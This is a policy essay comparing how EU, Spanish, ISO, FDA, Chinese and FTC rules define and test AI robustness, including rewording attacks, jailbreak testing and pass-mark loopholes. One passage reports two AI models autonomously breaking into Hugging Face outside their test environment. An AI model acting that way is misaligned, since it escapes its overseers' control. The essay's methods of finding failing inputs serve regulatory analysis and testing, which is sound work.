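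The provider would see about 25 changed answers in 10,000 variants, and could declare that the system's answer stayed the same 99.75% of the time. Yet all 1,000 reports would pass if their writers inserted the right word. Someone making an insurance claim for an invented theft needs only one of the five words, and could learn it from a friend whose report was accepted.

Let f(c) be the system's answer to a report c. The test estimates average sensitivity, which is the probability that f(c′) differs from f(c) when the provider picks both the report c and its variant c′ at random. Resistance to search depends on whether a person can find any variant that gets a different answer in the attempts they have. In this example, average sensitivity is 0.25%, but 100% of reports have a variant that passes.

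The random test would still be useful if the provider examined the failures instead of only counting them. The 10,000 variants contain 100,000 replacement words, so each of the five harmful words should appear about five times. A developer who looked through the 25 changed answers could probably spot the pattern. The developer could probably find words that make a true complaint look false in the same way. Honest victims do not choose their words at random, so a harmful word that is rare in the test could be common in real complaints.

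Random replacement also produces text that nobody would write. A person who wants to mislead the police will write a fluent report, and may change far more than 5% of it. Elsewhere in the guide, AESIA recommends TextAttack, a toolkit that searches for changes that fool language models. Running it on the same reports, with a limit on the number of queries, would come much closer to measuring resistance to search. Most people at a police station get only one attempt, but they can share wordings with each other, so the provider would need to account for that when choosing the limit.

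### The call for global guarantees

AESIA's general advice is much stricter than this example. The agency considers local and global robustness equally important for high-risk systems and wants providers to verify both, as far as the state of the art and the system's purpose and risks call for it. It also adopts the ISO wording about maintaining performance under all circumstances and says that testing whether a system can do this takes some kind of formal analysis.

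Testing with a random 5% change gives neither kind of guarantee, because it samples a few variants of each report, and even a local guarantee would have to cover all variants within a stated distance. Because local tests don't extend to other cases, AESIA suggests making them as extensive as possible. More tests will find more weak points, but they still don't give a guarantee.

The guide's other examples show how hard its advice is to follow. For the promotion system, the provider finds no suitable formal method and uses statistical and empirical tests instead. For the police system, the provider builds a function from the frequency of words in true and false reports, then compares its answers with the AI system's. AESIA calls this an incomplete formal method, but by its own definition a formal method proves a mathematical property over a domain, and agreement between two models on a set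 of reports doesn't prove one. The comparison could also hide the original problem, because a function built from word frequencies may depend on the same keywords.

AESIA also uses "guarantee" in a much weaker sense when it advises providers to document guaranteed minimum values for their robustness metrics and call in a human operator when the system falls below them. These minimums can be ordinary averages, since the guide's suggested metrics include F1 scores and mean errors. If the provider of a credit-scoring system wrote "guaranteed robustness of 98%", a bank could not tell whether the provider had proved something about 98% of applications or had promised an average. The guide's section on certifying robustness adds to the confusion by recommending software licences with ethical conditions, which restrict what people may do with a system but provide no evidence of how well it works.

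AESIA warns that formal methods may be unusable on tables that mix numbers, symbols and text. This is a fair warning about checking a finished credit-scoring model, but it doesn't apply to guarantees that a provider builds in from the start, such as monotonicity in debt, meaning that more debt never improves an applicant's score.

### Ordinary users as attackers

AESIA's *Cybersecurity guideline* covers deliberate attacks and interprets the Act more broadly than its wording suggests. AESIA accepts that attacks by third parties may come from users, "legitimate or not", who use the system for illicit purposes. The applicant who invents an income is then an attacker, even though the bank invited him to apply. The bar worker probably isn't, because she has no illicit purpose. The guide doesn't bind courts or other authorities, but a Spanish provider that tested only against outsiders would be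 ignoring its supervisor's advice.

The guide also gives the most direct advice on users who search for failing inputs. AESIA recommends limits for each user, device or internet address, and slower responses or blocks for suspicious sources. It suggests rounding outputs or adding noise so that attackers learn less from each answer. It also advises providers to keep a history of inputs to detect "extremely close" ones, then log them, raise an alarm or block them. A lender could use this to notice an application resubmitted with a slightly higher income. The same check would also flag an honest person correcting a typing error, so blocking every match would be a mistake.

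AESIA's guide proposes that one team develop the model and another test it by attacking it with full, partial or no knowledge of its workings. The guide doesn't specify how many attacks to attempt or what success rate is acceptable. The provider must list the system's vulnerabilities and the measures against them in the user manual, but need not report how often attacks succeed.

### Robustness of what, and to what?

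Tamponi and colleagues argue that assessing robustness requires answering two questions. The first, "robustness of what", is which aspect of performance has to stay stable. A filter that keeps harmful videos from children should above all avoid letting one through, while a shop may accept false alarms from a system that detects shoplifters. The second, "robustness to what", is which changes the system must withstand. The answers depend on the system's use, data and model type.

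They compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. One, on kidney cancer, used six kinds of adversarial attack at three strengths each. The other, on tuberculosis, trained a network on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both measured the area under the ROC curve before and after the attacks or the switch to American X-rays. A hospital that saw only the word "robust" and two similar numbers could easily assume the systems were equally robust, although one study tested resistance to attackers and the other tested average performance on a new population.

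For the credit-scoring system, a provider might state that the wrong-approval rate stays below 3% when applicants reword their job titles. This is far clearer than "the system is robust", but it omits how many rewordings each applicant may try. A threat model specifies that number, along with what the applicant knows and can see. If users can search for failing inputs, a statement of what the system is robust to should therefore always include the number of attempts allowed.

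Tamponi and colleagues doubt that general standards can settle such matters for every sector. They propose common principles and terms, with standards for each field that list the changes a system is likely to face. A public repository of tests and benchmarks would let providers suggest new methods before the next official revision. This would address the problem of standards becoming outdated quickly, but someone would have to stop providers from filling the repository with tests that their own products pass.

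There is also a good case for general standards, because they are easier to write and maintain, and the drafters have already missed two deadlines. Tamponi and colleagues report that the Commission's Joint Research Centre prefers a small number of requirements that apply across sectors, with specific rules only where strictly necessary. The Centre also expects the standards to be clear and prescriptive enough for particular uses. Tamponi and colleagues think it is hardly feasible for standards to be both this general and this prescriptive, and point out that the Commission's request to the standards bodies allows specifications for particular fields.

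The two sides are closer on reporting than on test design. A general standard can require every provider to state what its testers were allowed to change, how many attempts they had, what they knew and how often they succeeded, even though it cannot list every way to reword a loan application or alter an X-ray. Common Criteria already does something similar by rating attacker effort on a single scale. Rules for particular fields could then specify which changes to test, and banks could start comparing products before those rules exist.

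The table classes each document by the reading that fits its published content best.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-2, accuracy and robustness | DIN now lists separate projects for the two subjects | Not settled by its title |
| prEN 18229-4, accuracy | In development | Not settled by its published scope |
| prEN 18229-5, robustness | In development | Not settled by its title |
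| prEN 18282, cybersecurity | Draft | Relative to an attacker; no worst-case guarantee |
| ISO/IEC 24029-1 | Published | Worst-case in its definition, average-case in its statistical methods |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published | Worst-case, for the inputs that a proof covers |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Draft | Average-case, or relative to an attacker in adversarial tests |
| AESIA, accuracy guide | Published, not binding | Average-case, under real operating conditions |
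| AESIA, robustness guide | Published, not binding | Worst-case in its general advice, average-case in its examples |
| AESIA, cybersecurity guide | Published, not binding | Relative to an attacker, including ordinary users, but without a rate |
| Tamponi and colleagues | Academic proposal | Any of the three, if the provider specifies "of what" and "to what" |

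## How other laws word performance and robustness duties

European standards writers are still working out how to measure accuracy and robustness, but other rules already apply to AI products. The EU has separate duties for the most capable AI models, the United States reviews medical software, American consumer protection law covers advertising claims, and China sets pass marks for chatbots. A buyer who relies on any of these rules needs to know what the company must state or achieve, on which inputs, against which attackers, and who checks compliance.

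### Attack tests for the most capable models

A general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can perform many different tasks. The AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, meaning those whose advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attacks but doesn't mention such testing.

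The details are in a 2025 code of practice, which providers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits signatories to safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and its examples of such pressure are jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, in which someone retrains a model to remove its safeguards. Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model.

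The code covers most of a threat model. Signatories write scenarios for each risk, which include the attacker's goal, such as obtaining instructions for a biological weapon. They also have to consider how they release the model, which determines the attacker's access. Someone who can download a model can retrain it, while a customer of an online service may only be able to send prompts.

The evaluation rules account for the attacker's skill. Testers trying to bring out a model's dangerous capabilities must at least match what the people in the scenario could do with prompts, tools and computing time. A separate rule on testing safeguards requires state-of-the-art techniques, and signatories must take into account how people have already bypassed those safeguards.

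People who apply adversarial pressure to a model are often its own users. Article 15(5) leaves it unclear whether a loan applicant counts as an "unauthorised third party". The code avoids this problem by referring to adversarial pressure, which a paying customer clearly applies by rewording a request until the model answers.

The code's main omission is how much effort providers should assume an attacker will put into jailbreaking a model. It does specify this for outsiders who try to steal a model. Signatories must protect against the equivalent of about ten experienced professionals who start without access and spend several months and up to €1 million. The code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but this includes designing the tests and analysing the results. One provider could try 50 wordings of each dangerous request and another 5,000, and both could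 argue that they had followed the code.

Signatories to the code choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, with a safety margin in case people circumvent the safeguards. They may express the risk as a number or as a word such as "moderate". The code does not set a maximum attack success rate.

The checks are stricter than for credit scoring, where the provider assesses itself. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report with all relevant test results, a description of each test, and at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each test. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the provider can't find any or the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process. A bank that builds a loan assistant on the model doesn't receive this report, but it may get a public summary, which signatories publish only where necessary to assess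 or reduce the risk.

The report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the provider's case for the model's safety would no longer hold. This is more useful than the corresponding duty in Article 13, which requires the seller of a credit-scoring system, for example, to state circumstances that may affect its accuracy, but not what result would show that the declared figure was wrong.

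The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

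The AI Office still depends heavily on others to tell it about failures. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that two OpenAI models autonomously broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, outside their test environment, which OpenAI confirmed in July. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. The AI Office has since opened channels for public complaints and whistleblowers.

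None of this does much to protect a bank whose customers persuade its loan assistant to give them cheap loans. A bad loan isn't a systemic risk, so the model's provider may have tested thousands of requests about nerve agents but none about interest rates.

### Averages with error margins for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them. Its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), a non-binding draft, recommends what companies should submit if a device uses AI. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency made finishing the draft a priority for the 12 months from October 2026.

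Under the draft, the label of an app that checks photographs of moles for melanoma, for example, should give performance metrics, such as the share of melanomas the app finds and the share of harmless moles it correctly clears, each with a confidence interval. The label should also describe where the test data came from, how many cases there were and how experts decided the right answers. It should generally break down results by factors such as sex, age, race, disease severity and equipment.

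The reported figure is still average-case accuracy, but the buyer learns which population the average describes. The AI Act requires information about test data only "when appropriate". The FDA also wants companies to set their success criteria before the study, keep the test data from the model's developers, and explain any differences between the version they tested and the version they sell. These rules make it harder for a company to adjust its product or its targets until the test comes out well.

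For a device that helps doctors decide, the draft recommends considering how well the doctor and the device perform together. Studies of medical imaging software often compare doctors' results with and without it. Including the doctor can matter if someone is searching for a failure, because the doctor may notice that a patient has submitted images of the same mole five times.

A patient who wants a referral might change the lighting until the app flags a harmless mole. A study with one photograph per mole wouldn't show how often this works. However, the draft also recommends repeatability studies, where feasible and appropriate, which measure how much a device's output varies when it examines the same thing again.

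Suppose the company takes five photographs of each of 1,000 harmless moles. The app flags 20 moles on the first photograph and 60 on at least one of the five. The company could correctly state a false-alarm rate of 2%, but a patient who takes five photographs of a harmless mole has a 6% chance of a false alarm. To show this, the company would have to count the moles with at least one false alarm, rather than report only how often the photographs agreed. The study would still understate the success of patients who learn from each result, but a buyer would learn much more about repeated attempts from it than from the hypothetical credit provider's test.

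The draft puts deliberate deception in a separate chapter on cybersecurity. It lists "model evasion", in which attackers craft or modify inputs so that a model misclassifies them. Under the draft, companies should carry out at least fuzz testing, which feeds the device malformed inputs, and penetration testing, in which people try to break its security.

Fuzz testing and penetration testing may both miss the patient's trick. The patient's photographs are all valid files, so they aren't the kind of input that fuzz testing uses. A penetration test could include a search for misleading photographs, but the draft doesn't specify how many to try or call for an attack success rate on the label.

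The FDA suggests adversarial training, which teaches a model to cope with deceptive inputs, but warns that it can reduce accuracy and asks companies to explain how they handled the trade-off. A hospital comparing average error rates could then understand why a product trained this way had a slightly higher rate than a competitor that was easier to fool.

After a device goes on sale, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. The draft also describes plans for monitoring changes in performance, including those caused by changes in users' behaviour. Such monitoring could detect a rise in repeated photographs. But the FDA generally doesn't require a plan for devices that reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing one.

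The FDA is considering separate advice for devices that use generative AI. In August 2026, it asked for comments on how to evaluate these devices before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). Repeated attempts by users will probably matter more for these devices, since a patient can ask a chatbot the same question in many ways.

### A pass mark on a bank of questions

China's standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, sets its thresholds as fixed percentages. It took effect on 1 November 2025, according to a translation of the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The "T" in its number marks it as a recommended standard, but Tech Jacks Solutions, a commercial compliance website, says such standards become mandatory in practice when regulators rely on them. The site lists this standard's thresholds as criteria for registering a service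 with the Cyberspace Administration of China.

According to the website, a service must respond acceptably to at least 90% of 1,000 test questions and refuse at least 95% of 300 questions drawn from a bank of at least 500 that it should not answer. The standard builds on a technical document from February 2024, which also limited refusals of harmless questions to 5%, so a service couldn't pass by refusing everything.

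With a numerical threshold, a provider knows what it has to achieve and an authority can repeat the test. Neither Article 15 nor the EU code of practice sets one. Even with such thresholds, a service can pass with 100 unacceptable answers in the first test and 15 answers to forbidden questions in the second.

Those 15 answers could all be on one subject. If the 300 questions covered 20 subjects equally, each subject would have 15. A service that answered every question on one forbidden subject and refused all the others would score exactly 95%. Someone interested in that subject would get an answer on the first attempt.

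Like the credit provider's 2%, the pass mark does not specify what happens when users can rephrase their requests. A service that always answers the same 5% of forbidden requests and one that has an independent 5% chance of answering each new wording both have an expected score of 95%. Rephrasing doesn't help users of the first service, but it gives a user of the second a 51% chance of getting an answer within 14 wordings and a 99% chance within 90.

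A service can also pass a small test by luck. One that refuses only 94% of forbidden questions in the long run would pass a 300-question test about 28% of the time. If its provider could repeat the test with fresh questions and submit only the best result, much as a user can try different wordings until one works, the chance of passing within four tests would be about 73%.

A better test could keep the 95% threshold but count a question as refused only if the service refused it in all 20 different wordings. The service that always answers the same 5% of questions would still score about 95%. The one with an independent 5% chance of answering each wording would score about 36% and fail. The provider shouldn't know the wordings in advance.

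### Advertising claims and the evidence behind them

American consumer protection law doesn't generally require a company to declare an accuracy figure, but it does apply to claims the company chooses to make. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, expects companies to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. How much evidence they need depends on factors such as the type of claim, the harm it would cause if false and what experts in the field would consider sufficient.

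The FTC interprets a claim as a reasonable customer would understand it, including what it implies. A claim can therefore be about an average, every input or a particular attacker, depending on its wording.

IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, made a claim of the second kind when it said that photos and videos couldn't fool its software. In a December 2024 complaint, the FTC alleged that the company didn't have adequate evidence for this. The complaint also disputed IntelliVision's claims that the software had no racial or gender bias and was trained on millions of faces. According to the FTC, the training images showed about 100,000 different people. The company settled, and the final order of January 2025 requires it to have competent and reliable testing before it makes claims about accuracy, bias or the detection of fakes.

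A single photograph that unlocked the system would disprove the claim that none can. The FTC didn't need to find one, because the company's lack of evidence was enough for its case. Ordinary testing could hardly have supported such a strong claim. Even if the system had rejected all of 150 test photographs, the rule of three implies that the true share of photographs that unlock it could still be as high as 2%. The company could have made a more defensible claim by stating how many fakes it had tested and of what type.

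Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, a claim about average performance. In April 2025, the FTC alleged that independent testing had found an accuracy of only 53% on general-purpose content. Workado had said it developed the detector using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic text effectively. The final order, issued in August 2025, requires Workado to have reliable evidence for future claims about how well such products work.

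The FTC's case against Workado was about the reference distribution, meaning the kind of text on which the detector's accuracy was measured. An accuracy figure for academic writing could be correct and still mislead someone who wants to check a blog post. The case did not concern people who revise a text until the detector labels it human-written, although students have an obvious reason to do so.

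The FTC could plausibly extend its reasoning to such revisions. Teachers who buy a detector know that some students will try to beat it, so they may reasonably take "98% accurate" to cover those students' essays. The seller would then need evidence of the detector's accuracy on revised essays. That would go further than either FTC case, since neither required a company to measure success over repeated attempts.

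State authorities can bring similar cases. Pieces Technologies sells software that summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff, and it advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is a statement that an AI system makes up. The Texas attorney general alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate, and announced a settlement in September 2024. Pieces denied breaking the law. Under the settlement, if it advertises such figures, it must explain what they mean and how it calculated them, or have an independent auditor check them.

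An average error rate suits this product because nurses gain nothing from an invented diagnosis and won't search for inputs that produce one. But a hospital also needs to know what counts as "severe" and how many summaries were checked. To support a rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, Pieces would need about 300,000 representative summaries with no severe errors.

### Which approach would notice a failure found by search?

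Suppose a user tries 40 wordings, and the last one gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent. Under the EU code, the model's provider must look for such failures after release, for example through user feedback, rewards for people who report them, and monitoring of public forums. If a failure seriously undermines the provider's case that the model is safe, the provider must update its report to the AI Office. It must also give suitable outside evaluators free access to the model. If those evaluators follow certain rules, the provider may not retaliate against them for publishing what they find.

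Under the Chinese thresholds, the same chatbot could still pass. Even if testers added the successful wording to the next set of 300 questions, the score would change by only a third of a percentage point.

In the United States, the outcome would depend on what the company had claimed. A claim that nobody can jailbreak the model would be false, but a claim that it refuses 95% of harmful requests might still be true. The FTC would have to decide whether customers understood the second claim to cover 40 attempts. The FTC doesn't need to prove that the failure injured anyone, whereas a claim under EU product liability rules requires damage. But someone has to bring the failure to the FTC's attention, and the agency can't pursue every complaint.

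The FDA's rules would apply only if the chatbot were a medical device. They are better suited to detecting failures that harm patients than failures that users want. For example, a patient who gets an unnecessary referral after submitting five photographs is unlikely to report a malfunction.

The EU code is therefore the most likely of the four to bring a failure found by search to an authority's attention, but it covers few models and only very serious risks, so it wouldn't help the bank with its credit-scoring system. If the bank were American, consumer protection law could help it more, by requiring the provider to have evidence for an advertised figure of 2% as the bank could reasonably understand it.

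| Approach | What the company must state or achieve | On which inputs | Against whom | Who checks | Would it notice a failure found by search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | Documented attack tests; under the code, sufficiently robust safeguards | Those relevant to each risk scenario | People who misuse the model, without a fixed number of attempts | AI Office and, usually, outside evaluators | Probably, if it undermines the safety case for a systemic risk |
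| FDA draft guidance | Performance with confidence intervals; security tests reported separately | A described patient population and its subgroups | Nobody in the accuracy study; cyberattackers in the security tests | FDA, before sale for many devices | Possibly, through monitoring or reports of harm and malfunctions |
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | At least 90% acceptable answers and 95% refusals | Samples from banks of test questions | Nobody in particular | Cyberspace Administration, when a service registers | Not through the pass rates, unless testers add rewordings |
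| US consumer protection | Evidence for any claim the company makes | Those a reasonable customer would think the claim covers | Whoever the claim covers | FTC or state authorities, usually after a claim appears | Yes, if it contradicts the claim and someone reports it |

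## When a discovered failure contradicts a declaration

A buyer or authority that learns of a failure has to decide whether it proves the provider's figure wrong. Suppose a broker discovers that the hypothetical credit-scoring system approves almost any applicant whose job is entered as "project coordinator". The provider had declared 2% wrong approvals, and the bank concludes that this was false because the wording gets nearly everybody approved. The provider replies that it tested the system on 10,000 applications, counted 200 wrong approvals and reported exactly that. Both have their facts right, but they disagree about what the 2% meant.

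### The broker's wording under each reading

On the average-case reading, the discovered failure does not contradict the declaration. A 2% error rate means the system makes some mistakes, and the test population may have included very few project coordinators. To disprove the figure, someone would have to draw new applications from that population and find a clearly different rate.

The error rate in service rises once people start to use the wording. Suppose the wording works for 95% of those who use it, and the error rate for everyone else stays at 2%. The overall rate is then 2.9% if 1% of the applicants who deserve refusal use the wording, and 6.7% if 5% do. The rate exceeds 2.3%, the top of the provider's confidence interval, if about one in 300 of these applicants uses it, which is about 160 people a year at a bank that receives 50,000 such applications annually.

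Article 13 requires the provider to declare the level to expect in use. An honest forecast can turn out wrong, so it is fair to judge the declaration by what the provider could foresee when it wrote the instructions. The provider could hardly have foreseen this particular job title, but it could have foreseen that brokers would look for one like it. Once it learns of the title, it can no longer expect 2% at a bank whose applicants use it.

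A bank that looks only at defaults can suspect that the rate has risen above 2%, but it can't prove it. Some borrowers who stop paying were good risks who later lost their jobs, and the bank never learns which of the people it refused deserved refusal. To measure the rate, it would have to pick applications at random and check the facts in each by hand. If one application in five deserves refusal, an audit of 5,000 would include about 1,000 of these, and at a 2% rate the system should have approved about 20 of them.

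A worst-case declaration is much easier to disprove. If the provider had declared that changing the job title never turns a deserved refusal into an approval, one application would disprove it, as long as the broker changed only the title. If the broker had also changed the purpose of the loan, the result would not disprove the declaration, which didn't cover that change. "2% wrong approvals" is not a worst-case declaration, since it allows 200 failures.

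If the declared level is read as relative to an attacker, whether a failure contradicts it depends on who fits the attacker's description. Suppose the 2% was the success rate of applicants with five attempts and no inside information. The broker needed 300 attempts, so the declaration doesn't cover the broker's success. The broker's clients each apply once and nearly always succeed. If "no inside information" means no help from staff of the bank or the provider, the clients fit the description and the 2% is wrong for them. If it means no knowledge of earlier results, they don't fit, and their success doesn't contradict the figure.

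A single success can't disprove a rate above zero. If the bank picked five applicants at random from those who fit the description and three of them got through, that would be strong evidence against the 2% rate, because at that rate it would happen in only about one such sample in 13,000. Three successes reported on a broker's website are much weaker evidence, since brokers don't advertise their failures.

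The bank's argument therefore holds only if the 2% figure covered applicants who use failing inputs that others have found. The percentage alone doesn't show this, but the bank may find evidence of it elsewhere, for example in a brochure that recommends the system for open web forms.

### Can a true figure mislead?

Even if the 2% is true, it may mislead the bank. Recital 74, in the European Commission's edition, urges providers to give deployers performance information "free of misunderstandings or misleading statements". Avoiding misunderstandings is the more demanding part, because a correct number can cause one by leaving out what the reader needs. A bank that reads "2% wrong approvals" will probably plan for 2% among the people who use its web form.

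The provider could reasonably argue that a large bank employs statisticians who know what a test average is. That defence is weak against a small lender that bought the product because it has no statisticians. Even a good statistician can't work out the success rate for ten attempts from the rate for one.

The provider's knowledge also matters. Before the broker's discovery, the provider could have stated the 2% and added that it hadn't tested resubmission, without misleading anyone. If it made the same statement after the discovery, it would be concealing a known circumstance that Article 13 requires it to state. American authorities reach a similar result for advertising by asking what a reasonable customer would understand. Recital 74 creates no duty of its own, so a European authority would have to base its case on Article 13.

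The recital treats misleading figures partly as a measurement problem. It mentions EU law on legal metrology, which aims to ensure accurate measurements and fair transactions, and says the Commission should encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for AI. One accuracy figure is enough for a grocer's scale, which shows the same weight however often a customer weighs the same item, but the method for measuring a searchable system must also fix the number of attempts.

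### What the bank and the provider must do after the sale

Once the high-risk rules apply, a deployer must monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. How useful this monitoring is depends on the instructions. If the provider writes only "2%" in them, the bank has one number to watch and can barely measure it. If the provider adds that repeat applications raise the error rate, the bank knows to count them.

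A deployer that has reason to think the system may present a risk, even when used as instructed, must stop using it and tell the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority. As in the Act's misuse rules, the risk must be to health, safety or fundamental rights, so the bank's losses on bad loans aren't enough.

Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of financial services law. That exception refers only to monitoring, so a bank probably still has to report a risk and suspend the system. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Banks keep theirs with the records that financial services law requires. Six months would be too short for credit scoring, because many loans go bad later than that, and without the logs nobody could tell which job title a borrower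 had entered.

The provider might argue that the bank is partly to blame. Under Article 26, a deployer must ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls them. The provider could say that the bank designed the form and should have checked job titles against payslips. The bank could reply that applicants chose the words. The provider's argument would be stronger if its instructions had told the bank to check job titles.

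Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, the provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, from deployers or other sources, and use them to evaluate whether the system still complies. A forum where applicants exchange job titles is one of those other sources, so waiting for banks to complain would not be enough. One aim of the monitoring, according to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, is to take corrective action in good time. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties for Annex III systems begin.

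Providers must also report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them, under the European Commission's *Article 73*. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues, 2024) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident, which also includes serious damage to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Bad debts probably don't count as damage to property, but the case for reporting would be much stronger if the investigation revealed that the system penalised job titles that women tend to use.

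Suppose the bank's staff catch every false project coordinator before the money goes out. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues point out that the law is unclear about such near misses. If a potentially serious failure keeps happening but a later safeguard always prevents the harm, an authority might or might not treat the repetition as proof of poor risk management.

After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it and take corrective action. If the investigation would alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, the provider must inform the authorities first. For example, it would have to tell them before retraining the model to see whether the wording still caused the failure.

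### Market surveillance and fines

A market surveillance authority that has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk must evaluate it against all the Act's requirements, according to the European Commission's *Article 79*. The evaluation can therefore cover the declaration even if something else prompted it. If the system doesn't comply, the authority orders the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. A provider that corrects the system must do so throughout the EU. If the provider fails to act, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country, and this measure stands if neither the Commission nor another national authority objects within three months.

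If the system is accurate enough and only the declaration is wrong, the provider may only have to rewrite a page of the instructions. That would still help the bank, which could decide whether to keep the product once it knew the true figure. Article 79 has applied since 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 79*), but until December 2027 an authority can't fault the provider of a credit-scoring system for a missing declaration.

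Which authority supervises a system depends on who built it. The Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), makes the EU's AI Office solely responsible for supervising most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions that include certain systems from financial institutions. A loan assistant that a model developer sells under its own name would usually come under the AI Office, while a bank's own scoring system would stay with national supervisors. A national authority can ask the AI Office to look into a suspected infringement, and the Office then has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers. In that time, a wording that triggers the failure could spread through a forum and cause most of its harm.

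According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, people affected by a system may complain to an authority and obtain an explanation of a decision based on an Annex III system. The explanation helps someone the system unfairly refused, but it also gives hints to someone searching for failures.

*Article 99 Penalties* sets a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for providers that breach their obligations under Article 16. Those obligations include compliance with Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. Section 2 contains Articles 13 and 15, so a wrong or incomplete declaration can lead to such a fine. Deployers face the same maximum for breaching their obligations under Article 26.

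The Act also has a specific fine for misleading information, of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. But Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99* shows that this fine covers only replies to requests from authorities or notified bodies, so a provider doesn't incur it for misleading a bank.

To fine the provider over the 2%, an authority would need to show more than the broker's success. It might find that the provider tested the system on branch customers but sold it for web forms, or that the provider knew about the wording and didn't disclose it. The broker's discovery gives the authority a good reason to request the test reports, which could contain such evidence.

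### Product liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), lets injured people claim compensation from manufacturers, which fines don't provide. Under a correction from May 2026, the directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service on or after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the previous directive, from 1985.

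Under the pre-signature text of the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), software counts as a product, and a recital says that AI providers should count as manufacturers. Claimants have to prove the defect, the damage, and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The credit-scoring example falls almost entirely outside the directive. The directive compensates only natural persons, which excludes the bank. It covers death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of private data. Pure economic loss and discrimination aren't grounds for a claim on their own, so an applicant wrongly refused a mortgage would normally have no claim under the directive. The directive doesn't affect other claims, such as those for breach of contract.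 A bank that wants compensation if the declared 2% turns out to be wrong should therefore put the figure in its purchase contract, along with the population and number of attempts it covers.

The directive is more relevant to a face-recognition lock on a private house. Suppose the manufacturer advertises that the lock rejects 99% of masks, and a burglar wearing a well-made mask gets in and injures the owner.

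The lock is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider how the manufacturer presented the lock, how people can be expected to use it and which cybersecurity requirements apply. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, the court also considers any failure to do so. One successful mask doesn't prove a defect, because people don't expect a lock to stop every burglar. The advertised 99% may raise the level of safety that people can expect. Advertising a lower figure wouldn't necessarily protect the manufacturer, because under recital 31 a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

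The owner probably doesn't have the manufacturer's test results. If the owner presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can also protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the lock is defective.

A court also presumes a defect if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements that protect against the kind of damage that occurred. For a high-risk AI system, a breach of the security requirements in Article 15 could trigger this presumption. It is less clear that a mistake in the instructions would, because the claimant has to connect the requirement to the injury.

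The same presumption applies if a product obviously malfunctions in reasonably foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances, such as a glass bottle that explodes, the directive's example. Recital 46 links foreseeable use to lawful behaviour, so the burglary probably doesn't qualify. But if technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the owner only needs to show that one is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The court also presumes the causal link if the damage is typical of the defect. Manufacturers may rebut all these presumptions.

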